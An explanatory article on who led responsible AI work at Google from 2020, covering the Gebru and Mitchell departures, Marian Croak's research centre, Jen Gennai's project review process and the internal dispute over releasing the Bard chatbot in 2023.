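# Who has led responsible AI at Google since 2020: Marian Croak, Jen Gennai and their successors

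## Why did Google reorganize its AI ethics work in 2021, and what was Marian Croak put in charge of?

"Responsible AI" is technology companies' term for work to understand and prevent the harms their AI systems may cause, such as unfair treatment of some groups or the spread of false information. By 2020 many people at Google were doing this work in separate teams. In February 2021 Google put several of the research teams under one vice-president, the engineer Marian Croak, in a new centre called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. The reorganization came eleven weeks after Google forced out Timnit Gebru, its best-known AI ethics researcher, and one day before it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the Ethical AI team with Gebru.

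The rules that this work was meant to serve date from June 2018. That spring thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and dozens resigned over it, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The company responded with its AI Principles, which Google described as "concrete standards" for research and products. They set seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available only for uses that fit the other six. The company also named four kinds of application it would not design or deploy:

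- Technologies that cause overall harm, or are likely to. Where Google sees a material risk of harm, it will go ahead only if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and then with safety constraints.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone to do so.
- Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in breach of internationally accepted norms.
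- Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first exclusion had an exception, and Google decided when it applied. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. The list remained in place until Google rewrote the AI Principles in February 2025.

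Putting rules like these into practice takes two kinds of work. Researchers study how AI systems go wrong, work out how to measure the failures and build tools to address them. A governance team checks individual projects against the rules and advises on whether and how they should launch. Croak's centre did the research, and the Responsible Innovation team under Jen Gennai did the governance. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) introduced the two women to the public in just those terms. Journalists often called Croak the head of AI ethics at Google, which makes her job sound wider than it was.

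### How Gebru and Mitchell lost their posts

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and now power chatbots. They argued in the draft that the models take a great deal of energy and money to train, that their training data are too large to check for bias, that they draw effort away from more promising research, and that their fluent text can easily fool people, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had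 reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after preparing her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that the company was "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, defended the decision on the paper, saying the paper ignored recent work on making the models more efficient and less biased. Mitchell then used a script to collect notes from her work email on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to Axios's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

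The dispute was about more than one paper. Since June 2020 Google had required an extra round of review for research on "sensitive topics", including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Reviewers had asked for changes to at least three AI papers to avoid showing Google's technology in a bad light. One co-author, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google replied that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately. Many of Google's researchers no longer believed they could publish findings the company disliked, and a reorganization alone could not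 fix that.

### The reorganization of 18 February 2021

Croak already knew about the dispute. She sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the committee of senior executives that rules on Google's hardest AI cases, and Simonite reports that Gebru had told her about the paper and that Croak had asked to see a copy. Grant and Bass (2021) report in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that, a few days after Gebru's exit, Croak moderated a meeting at which researchers and the Black Googlers Network faced Dean and Kacholia.

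Croak reported to Dean. She took over the Ethical AI team, which Kacholia had overseen, along with groups working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and the engineers who built fairness products. Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021) also lists accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms among her areas of responsibility.

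Accounts differ on how many teams were involved. News reports that week said ten. Tulsee Doshi, the centre's head of product, later remembered five or six, while Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) refers to "dozens of research and technical teams". The larger figure probably includes small groups within the ten, or teams that joined later, but Google never published a list.

Croak became known for her work on internet telephony, which carries voice calls as data. According to Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, she held more than 200 patents and had spent six years as a Google vice-president, working on site reliability (keeping the company's services running) and public Wi-Fi for India's railways. Axios pointed out in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) that none of her work related directly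 to ethical AI. That is a fair description of her research, but her doctoral dissertation dealt with the social causes of bias between groups, and she had seen the company's difficult cases as a member of the review council.

Members of the Ethical AI team were unhappy with the announcement. They learned of their new boss from a Bloomberg story the evening before, VentureBeat reported, and one complained of being "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021). Google's blog post and six-minute video did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. Gebru, who had once confided in Croak, said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimize what Dean and his subordinates had done. In a staff meeting that day, however, Croak said that she respected Gebru and that what had happened was unfortunate.

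In the blog interview, Croak said the field was young and full of conflict, and that she wanted people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way". That wording may have bothered a team whose leader had just lost her job over a critical paper. Croak compared the situation to her years in telephony, when she had to get fast-moving internet engineers to work with slower, more methodical colleagues. There were "huge conflicts", which settled in time. But the comparison is limited, because those engineers presumably agreed on what a working phone call was, while Google's managers and ethics researchers disagreed about whether certain criticism should be published at all.

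The next day, a Friday, Dean apologized to staff for the handling of Gebru's exit but did not release the findings of the company's inquiry into it. Google fired Mitchell within hours. At a meeting that day, Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Croak told the staff, "Please hold me fully responsible for trying to turn around that situation."

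Google later said that "after a prominent researcher left" it had updated its research review to make it more consistent and transparent, appointed human-resources specialists to look at certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled its employee retention team. But in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left the Ethical AI team in February 2022, described the review as arduous and "arbitrary", with a paper's fate depending on who reviewed it. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether the process had changed, although it had already announced the reform. A Google source had told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The rules may well have become clearer without giving researchers any more freedom.

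In May 2021 Croak also said that her team would double to 200 researchers and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had agreed to a larger operating budget for testing code and products for harm, according to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. She gave no timetable and no sum, as Tech Brew noted in *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). Hanna said a year later that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Google's own figures don't show whether it had. Google described the centre as "growing to 200 experts" at the end of 2021, and in March 2022 it gave only a combined figure of more than 200 people for Croak's and Gennai's teams, though it had good reason to announce that the centre had reached its target if it had done so.

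The centre had to rely mostly on persuasion. It was part of Google Research, separate from Search, Ads and YouTube, and those divisions did not have to consult it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the centre, told Tech Brew that product teams worked with it only when its staff could convince them that ethics would improve what they were building. If they couldn't, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". Lemoine still thought Google was heading in the right direction, and said that YouTube and the SafeSearch team, which hear from users when something goes wrong, did ask the centre for help.

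### What the centre produced

Much of the centre's output was research papers and free software. Fairness Indicators helps developers evaluate a model's fairness, and Know Your Data shows what a dataset contains and which labels tend to occur together. In 2022 the centre also gave product teams a long questionnaire for rating how closely their machine learning followed good practice. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Croak (2023) reported that her researchers' methods had cut unexpected shocking results in Google Search by 30%, with the largest improvements on searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender.

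Data cards show how the centre worked with the rest of the company. A data card is a structured document that accompanies a dataset and describes where the data came from, how its makers built and tested it, and what it is good for. Google's translation team had built a dataset to detect gender errors. Spanish often omits the subject of a sentence, so "Recibió el premio" in a biography could mean "he received the prize" or "she received the prize", and a system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess the pronoun. The team collected Wikipedia biographies of equal numbers of men and women from 90 countries. Because the testers knew each person's gender, they could count the wrong pronouns. A newer model that also read the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

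Gennai's reviewers recommended that the team publish a data card, and Mahima Pushkarna, a designer at Croak's centre, helped to make it. A data card tells outside developers the limits of a dataset before they rely on it. This one covers translation between English and Spanish and between English and German, and Wikipedia had fewer biographies of non-binary people to draw on. Google said little about the idea's origins. Mitchell and Gebru's team had developed model cards, a similar document for finished models, and Gebru had earlier proposed datasheets for datasets. A few people can document a curated set of biographies, but the method is harder to apply to the training data that Gebru and Mitchell's disputed paper criticised, which is so vast that nobody can say what is in it.

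The Monk Skin Tone Scale addresses a problem in testing whether a camera or face detector works equally well for everyone. Engineers sort test pictures by skin tone and compare the error rates. The industry usually used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a Harvard dermatologist devised in 1975 to judge how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Its six points are weighted towards lighter skin because it burns more easily. If the darker tones share only a point or two, a product can fail on the darkest skin while the average error rate for the whole group still looks acceptable.

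Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin tone, developed a ten-tone scale from his research in the United States and Brazil. Croak's centre worked with him to test it for machine learning and in 2022 released it for anyone to use. In a US study, participants found that it represented their own skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale did, and about as well as a 40-shade cosmetics palette. Forty shades would have been too many, because people labelling photographs can't reliably tell such close shades apart in poor light, and each group of pictures would be too small for sound statistics. Google used the scale in its Pixel 7 phone, Google Photos and image search. The US study doesn't show whether these products then made fewer mistakes on dark skin, but the scale makes it possible to test this. Google traced interest in the scale to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of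 bias in facial analysis that Gebru co-wrote.

### What Croak said about the risks

In a March 2022 interview with Jana, Croak defined responsible AI as "the technical realization of our AI Principles". Her researchers measured a system's fairness, transparency, interpretability, robustness and privacy. "When gaps occur, we fix them," she said. This engineer's definition depends on somebody having already decided what counts as a gap. Croak knew that deciding this was the hard part, and when she took the job she had asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

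The difficulty is partly mathematical. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The program's maker disputed the analysis. One definition of fairness requires false alarms to be equally common in both groups. Another requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in both. When the recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups, no imperfect program can satisfy both definitions. More research cannot settle which one to use, and Croak did not say in these interviews who at Google should decide.

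Croak gave somewhat different reasons for the work on different occasions. In May 2021 she told a business audience that unethical AI "severely damages the brand". As an example, she said her team had helped find that an algorithm for detecting abnormal heart rhythms through a phone made more errors on darker skin, which Google had to address before release. In November 2022, at the company's AI@ event, she said the AI Principles put users and their safety above ordinary business considerations, according to Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsbile AI*. The argument about the brand is easier to make inside a company, but it doesn't help when a harmful product is also profitable.

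She spoke most directly about generative AI, which produces text and images, at AI@. She warned about toxic and biased output, deepfakes that wear down trust in the news, and misinformation that blurs what is real. She wanted users to have more control so that they would work with a system instead of letting it take over. She hoped to see responsible AI "baked into the system" because she did not want the principles to be "just words on paper". In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (January 2023) called defining and minimizing AI risks "especially urgent" for the coming year.

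In the February 2021 video, Croak had talked about self-driving cars and diagnosing disease, but not about large language models, the subject of the paper that led to Gebru's exit. By the end of 2022 she was publicly discussing two of that paper's four criticisms, biased output and deceptive text. In these statements she did not discuss the other two, which were the energy and money that large models consume and the research they crowd out. She also did not discuss severe dangers such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, which Google DeepMind, the laboratory that later took in her centre, would come to test its models for.

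## How did Jen Gennai's team review Google's AI projects?

Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team usually approved projects on the condition that their makers changed something. Google has also described a few refusals, most of which came from senior executives or from committees in its Cloud division.

Gennai came from operations and user research. She has no computer science degree, and she told Jana that she had once been sure she would work for environmental non-profits. At Google she led user research for years in Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of the company's services, and she had worked on algorithmic fairness since 2014, according to Stanford Law School. In 2017 she helped write the AI Principles. When Google published them the next year, she founded the team that would apply them. It started with about six full-time employees and came to include social scientists, ethicists,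 lawyers and former diplomats, some of them part-time.

### From request to decision

Any team at Google could ask for a review, and the reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. Google set out the steps in a one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, and Kathy Meier-Hellstern, a director in Croak's centre, described them in much the same way in her slides *Responsible AI for Generative Models* (2023).

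The reviewers first worked out which of the AI Principles applied. They gathered facts about the project, looked for similar past cases and consulted colleagues who specialized in privacy, security or fairness. Then they considered how large, severe and likely each possible harm was, and how far it could be reduced. They did the same for the benefits. They then recommended tests and changes, and the project team adjusted its plans. Finally, the reviewers made a decision or passed the case up to senior executives. The decision could become a precedent for later reviews.

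Google's work on synthetic speech went through all of these steps. A research group had written a paper on a system that could learn to imitate a new speaker with much less data than usual. This could help people who have lost their voices, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate someone. In 2019 Google said the paper was in line with the AI Principles, because the system needed better recordings than a person could simply take from the internet and listeners could still tell the copy from the real speaker.

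Using the technology in products was a bigger question because many products might adopt it, so the reviewers consulted a group of senior technical and business leaders. They recommended approval for Google's own products, provided that users consented and the device had privacy and security protections. They did not approve open-sourcing the models for anyone to download, because someone might use them for deepfakes, as Google reported in July 2020. The distinction makes sense because Google can restrict or withdraw its own products but can't take back models that others have copied.

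### Who could decide what

Google described three tiers in its 2021 report. The lowest was the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience and abuse. The second was a set of review bodies. Gennai's team served the whole company, Google Cloud and the hardware and health divisions had their own committees, and a privacy council checked every project for privacy problems. The highest was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), the executive committee on which Croak had sat. Its membership rotated, and it ruled on individual cases and set policies that affected several product areas.

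Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organizations, had two review committees called "Iced Tea" and "Lemonaid". Iced Tea reviewed products meant for many customers, and Lemonaid reviewed systems that a single customer wanted Google to build, according to Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*. One customer wanted software to judge how stressed support-line callers were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google turned the project down because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity.

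Accounts of Lemonaid's membership differ. Google described a committee of four senior executives who all had to agree. A Reuters article, which Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), put the membership at about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The larger group may have discussed the deals before the four executives voted on them.

The power of Gennai's own reviewers is less clear. In the one-page outline, they "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" a project, unless it might affect several products, in which case the executives decide. But Google said in its 2022 report that reviewers "provide launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a thorough rework. If they only gave guidance, they needed somebody else to act on it to stop a launch. In 2021 Google also "encouraged" employees to use the review process, which suggests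 that it was optional for many teams. By 2023 the company said it was reviewing every generative AI project.

Everyone in the three tiers worked for Google. In December 2018 Google said it would add an external advisory group, but the structure it described three years later did not have one. Reviewers could still bring in outsiders for particular cases. For example, before Google Cloud released a tool for recognizing celebrities in pictures, the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility assessed how it might affect privacy and freedom of expression. The findings influenced the tool's design and the rules for using it.

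### How reviewers weighed a harm

In 2022 Gennai's team adopted a new risk assessment framework. It defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers were to start from the *inherent risk*, the risk before any filters, restrictions or other controls.

To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose a large company uses an AI tool to answer a million emails a day. One reply in 1,000 is rude, and the reviewers give rudeness a magnitude of 2. If likelihood means the chance per reply and frequency means the number of replies, the daily risk from rudeness is 2 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000, or 2,000. One reply in 100,000 reveals another customer's medical details, which the reviewers give a magnitude of 500, so the daily risk from leaks is 500 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000, or 5,000. The team should therefore deal with the leaks first, even though they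 are a hundred times rarer than the rude replies.

If the team then adds a filter that catches nine leaks out of ten, the risk from leaks falls to 500, and rudeness becomes the bigger problem. But these figures depend on magnitudes that nobody can measure. If the reviewers had rated a leak at 100 instead of 500, its inherent risk would have been 1,000, half that of rudeness. The formula is useful for making reviewers state their assumptions, but they still have to estimate how bad a leak is.

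Reviewers also had to consider the harm of *not* launching. If the company's staff already leak medical details 20 times a day, and the unfiltered tool would do so 10 times, holding the tool back exposes more people. Google's own example was AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. Counting such harms is reasonable, but it gives every product team an argument for launching, since almost any product helps somebody.

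To help reviewers think of harms in the first place, the framework came with a taxonomy, which Google based on a review of earlier research. This was probably the work of Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. Many of them worked at Google, and one, N'Mah Yilla-Akbari, appears to have been on Gennai's team. They went through 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five classes:

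- Representational harms, such as a system that stereotypes or demeans a group.
- Allocative harms, such as a system that unfairly denies people loans or jobs.
- Quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some people than for others.
- Interpersonal harms, such as stalking or harassment with the help of the technology.
- Social system harms, such as the spread of misinformation.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledged that any classification draws attention to some problems and away from others.

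Some of the AI Principles needed interpretation before reviewers could apply them. Google had promised not to build surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms", but countries disagree about those norms and even about what counts as surveillance. In 2022 the team tried out a procedure for such cases. Reviewers asked what the technology would do, then who would use it, and then which safeguards were available, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. With outside help, Google also decided that any acceptable use had to be at least legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate.

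The reviewers used this procedure on Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, and concluded that its value for environmental research outweighed the possible harm. Cloud had a harder case when it considered software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Andrew Moore, who ran Cloud's AI business, told Kahn that managers might use it to block a union, or a repressive government might use it to track dissidents. Google was wary of building it, even though it was meant to protect workers.

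### Imagen and the ban on generating people

Google's fullest account of a refusal concerns Imagen, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The reviewers recognized that if people could generate any image of a human, some would make deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes or degrading stereotypes. Google therefore blocked the model from generating people, even in internal tests.

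Testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could already generate images of people. To find a safe way to relax the ban, researchers generated 20,000 images of human faces and tested whether existing face-detection software could identify and block the photorealistic ones. Google said the software worked well on generated images but gave no error rate. The company then allowed images of people as long as they contained no photorealistic faces. For example, a tester could now ask for a cartoon of a nurse, but not a convincing photograph of one.

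This reduced the danger of deepfakes but not of stereotypes, because cartoons can also depict every nurse as a woman. Imagen relied on huge, mostly unsorted collections of web material. Preliminary checks suggested that it favoured lighter skin, matched professions to Western gender stereotypes, and had social and cultural biases even in pictures without people. Google decided not to release the model to the public without further safeguards.

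The case is good evidence that a review could hold back a prominent model. But apart from any harm to the public, Imagen's pictures of people were also a weakness in the product, because human evaluators liked them much less than its other pictures. Google soon changed its position. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company said it had weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who need high-quality images. It had agreed to make technology for photorealistic images of people available, with strict testing and filters.

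### Credit scoring, emotions and language models

In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee considered tools for judging whether people were good candidates for a loan. It concluded that, with the data and technology then available, such tools could put people at a disadvantage because of their race or gender, and it reaffirmed this in mid-2020. That September, a financial company asked Google to help it decide whom to lend money to. The Lemonaid committee discussed the request for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October, because the system would have to learn from past data and could repeat past discrimination. Google Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness.

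The pause was still in force at the end of 2021, although Cloud had expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The committee told the sales team that Cloud still hoped to develop such tools once research into unfair bias had advanced enough.

Also in 2020, the ATRC held back new services that claim to read people's emotions. Gennai told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. In 2021, Iced Tea followed this ruling and reviewed a service that Google had released six years earlier to sort photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A precedent could affect existing products as well as new proposals.

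In 2021, after the dispute over Gebru's paper, the ATRC considered large language models. It ruled that research on them could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. Google did not say whether a model had to pass the review or only undergo it. The distinction became important when the company hurried to release its chatbot Bard.

LaMDA, which Google built for conversation, was the language model it reviewed most visibly. Google was concerned about unfair output, factual errors and people's tendency to attribute human qualities to machines. By 2022 LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews, some of them for AI Test Kitchen, an app that let outsiders try limited versions of it. In June of that year Blake Lemoine, who worked in Croak's centre, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. According to Metz (2022), in *No, Google's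 AI is not sentient*, Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had examined his evidence and that it did not support his claim. Google also cited the eleven reviews.

The eleven reviews may have been thorough, but Google did not say what each one covered or what changes the reviewers asked developers to make. It gave the same number in June and in its report on the year, so either the reviewers completed no more reviews in between or the company repeated an old figure.

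### What the number of reviews can tell

Google carried out more than 100 reviews in the six months after it published the AI Principles. The company said most of the projects fitted the principles. It modified some and held back a small number, including a general-purpose facial recognition service. The central team conducted "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. In 2023 the number "more than doubled", to more than 500, and most of these were about putting generative AI into products.

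If the 2023 total was only a little above 500, the 2022 total can't have been much more than 250. The pace in the first six months was equivalent to 200 reviews a year, so the number may have grown little until generative AI arrived, unless Google changed what it counted as a review.

In 2022 reviewers approved most projects for launch "if the reviewers' suggestions are applied". This may be a sign of success, if the reviewers caught problems early and persuaded teams to fix them. Or the reviewers may have found it difficult to refuse anything that a powerful division wanted. To tell which explanation is closer to the truth, an outsider would need to know how many projects the reviewers rejected, how often teams ignored their suggestions, and how many products Google launched without asking them.

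Google doesn't publish a list of refusals. It chose which ones to describe, and it had an obvious reason to choose those that made it look careful. The credit-scoring decision shows that a review could cost Google business, but a few examples can't establish how often this happened. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent, but added, "I don't think it's realistic."

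### What Gennai said about her work

Gennai told Jana in 2022 that "the key is ethical deployment", meaning deliberate steps to ensure that technology works as its makers intend and doesn't lead to malicious or unintended harm. She wanted repeatable processes and a governance structure that held people accountable, because she didn't think good intentions were enough. In an earlier talk transcribed by VoiceTube, she described herself as an operations manager whose job was to make ethical considerations "deliberate, actionable, and scalable" across Google.

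Soon after Croak's appointment, Gennai told the software company HubSpot in an interview that her group avoided calling itself the ethics team because people disagree about what is ethical, and because the name might imply that colleagues were behaving unethically. This was probably good diplomacy, since reviewers needed product teams to come to them. It also let her team avoid saying outright that a project was wrong, even though reviewers sometimes have to say so.

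Gennai compared the work to sustainability, which she had studied. She said that nobody ever "solves" fairness, but people can keep improving it. She admitted that outsiders were suspicious of her team's motives and accountability, and answered that its members believed in the work and had seen the difference it made. Outsiders had no way to check this, though it may well be true.

In these two interviews she talked about how Google should govern itself and did not discuss regulation. Google said in its official recommendations on regulating AI that self-regulation is "vital" but "not enough", and that governments, academics and civil society should help set the boundaries. Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters in 2021 that they would welcome clear rules, provided these were flexible enough to keep up with new technology.

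## What happened when reviewers objected to the release of Bard?

In March 2023 two members of Gennai's team advised Google not to release Bard, the chatbot it had built to compete with ChatGPT. Gennai changed their evaluation and sent it to senior executives, who approved a limited launch. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. People familiar with the review say she removed the advice and played down the risks. Gennai says she corrected mistakes and listed more risks.

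The New York Times and Bloomberg made the dispute public in April 2023. The Times article, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. The Bloomberg article, reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers.

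### Why Google was in a hurry

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, but three people told the Times that the company considered it too risky to release. The start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people used it in its first five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, began building the technology into its own products. People who can ask a chatbot a question have less reason to use Google Search, the company's main business.

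Google's leaders have explained the earlier wait as caution. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that executives testified at an antitrust trial in October 2023 that the company had tried to be slow and careful with AI, though the trial also gave them a reason to play down Google's strength. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said Google had hesitated because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Gebru told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that the people warning of harm had never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. Her explanation fits the timing better. The technology can't have become much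 safer in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting. ChatGPT had also shown that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, which Google could not have known before.

In December Google's leaders declared a "code red". They also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", according to a January 2023 Times report that Khaleej Times carried. Reviewers were to approve AI projects more quickly, teams would find ways to review their own work, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Faster reviews can still be strict, but letting teams review themselves and accepting more risk change who judges a product and what standard it has to meet.

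Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the Advanced Technology Review Council that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and that its members should fast-track AI projects. Gennai attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. She recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She also said that some of the executives had answered that they would maintain safety standards.

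Gennai met with her team that December. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public, and in some, such as child safety, a product must reach 100 percent. According to Bloomberg, Gennai suggested that the team might have to compromise in other categories to release products faster. "On 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said, adding that this could be enough for a launch.

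Bloomberg didn't explain what the percentages measured. If they were the share of test prompts a chatbot answered without bias, going from 99% to 80% would mean 20 biased answers in every 100 instead of one. If they were the share of checklist items completed, the effect would depend on which items the team left out. Gennai's reported reason for not demanding 99% on fairness was speed, though there is also a case for a lower target because people disagree about how to define fairness. She was talking about products in general, three months before the Bard evaluation, so her remark doesn't show what Bard scored.

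### What staff found when they tried Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023). Google asked employees to test the chatbot before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

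These were informal tests, and people are more likely to post alarming answers than ordinary ones. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But an answer that could kill a diver is a serious finding even if it is rare, because Google has so many users that it has to expect someone to ask.

At a staff meeting shortly before the release, an employee asked why Google wanted to apply a system that is bad at facts to search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied, "Bard is not search." He described it as a creative companion, according to Fortune (2023), but added, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search."

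### The evaluation, and what Gennai did with it

Gennai's team had already documented concerns that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. The reviewers believed it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release, two people familiar with the process told the Times.

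The same two people said Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and downplayed the severity of the risks. Bloomberg, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that she "overruled" the evaluation.

Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business, who then "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

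The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Gennai agrees that she changed the document. In the statements the two organizations quoted, she did not deny removing the recommendation, and what she told the Times would be a reason to remove it. She could also have both added risks and downplayed their severity, because an evaluation can list more harms while rating each one as milder.

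Bloomberg's and Gennai's accounts conflict over whether the changes made the document more accurate. Google hasn't published either version, so outsiders can't compare them. The accounts also conflict over who decided. "Overruled" suggests that Gennai made the decision herself, while she says she passed it up to people with more authority. Her account is more precise on this point, and Bloomberg printed nothing that contradicts it. But if the document reached the executives without the recommendation, she had decided part of the matter before they saw it.

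A third account came out in early 2024, when an anonymous former employee told Fox that the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses. According to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, Google replied that these were "old claims" that reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products. Fox had only one source, but two people had already told the Times much the same. Fox's source may have been one of those two, in which case the third account adds little.

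The former employee also complained that many of the people who completed reviews at Google had no technical background and didn't understand how the systems worked. If that was true of the Bard reviewers, they may well have made assumptions that needed correcting, which would support Gennai. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg described the reviewers' qualifications.

### Who could have stopped the release

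The two reviewers could not make the decision themselves. Google's published outline of the process said that senior executives would decide when a project might affect several products, and Google was planning to put the same kind of technology into Search and many other products. Referring the case to senior executives therefore followed the rules.

The reason for removing the recommendation is less clear. Executives deciding on a launch would presumably want to know that the product's reviewers had advised against it. If Gennai thought her reviewers were wrong, she could have forwarded their advice along with her objections. The executives may have learned of the advice another way, especially as thousands of employees had seen a message asking Google not to launch, but neither report establishes whether they did.

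Gennai might not have been able to stop Bard either. Pichai wanted it released, and Walker had told the review council so. Gennai did not name the leaders who approved the launch, so it is unclear whether they were Pichai and Walker. A year earlier, Google had held back its image generator Imagen even though other companies offered similar models, but Imagen's rivals did not threaten Search. At Microsoft, too, ethicists and other employees had warned in writing about a planned chatbot, and the company released it anyway. Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that worrying at that moment about things the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Because both companies acted in much the same way, competition probably explains Bard's release better than Gennai's choices do.

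Below the executives, reviewers had little leverage over product teams. Safety and ethics staff told Bloomberg they had orders not to obstruct the generative AI tools or try to kill them. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud, apart from research papers and some sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. The former employee who spoke to Fox said that reviewers could ask a team to test its product, but the team could refuse. Some staff wanted to examine Bard's training data because early results worried them, but, according to this source, they were told that Google was losing to ChatGPT and had to get to market.

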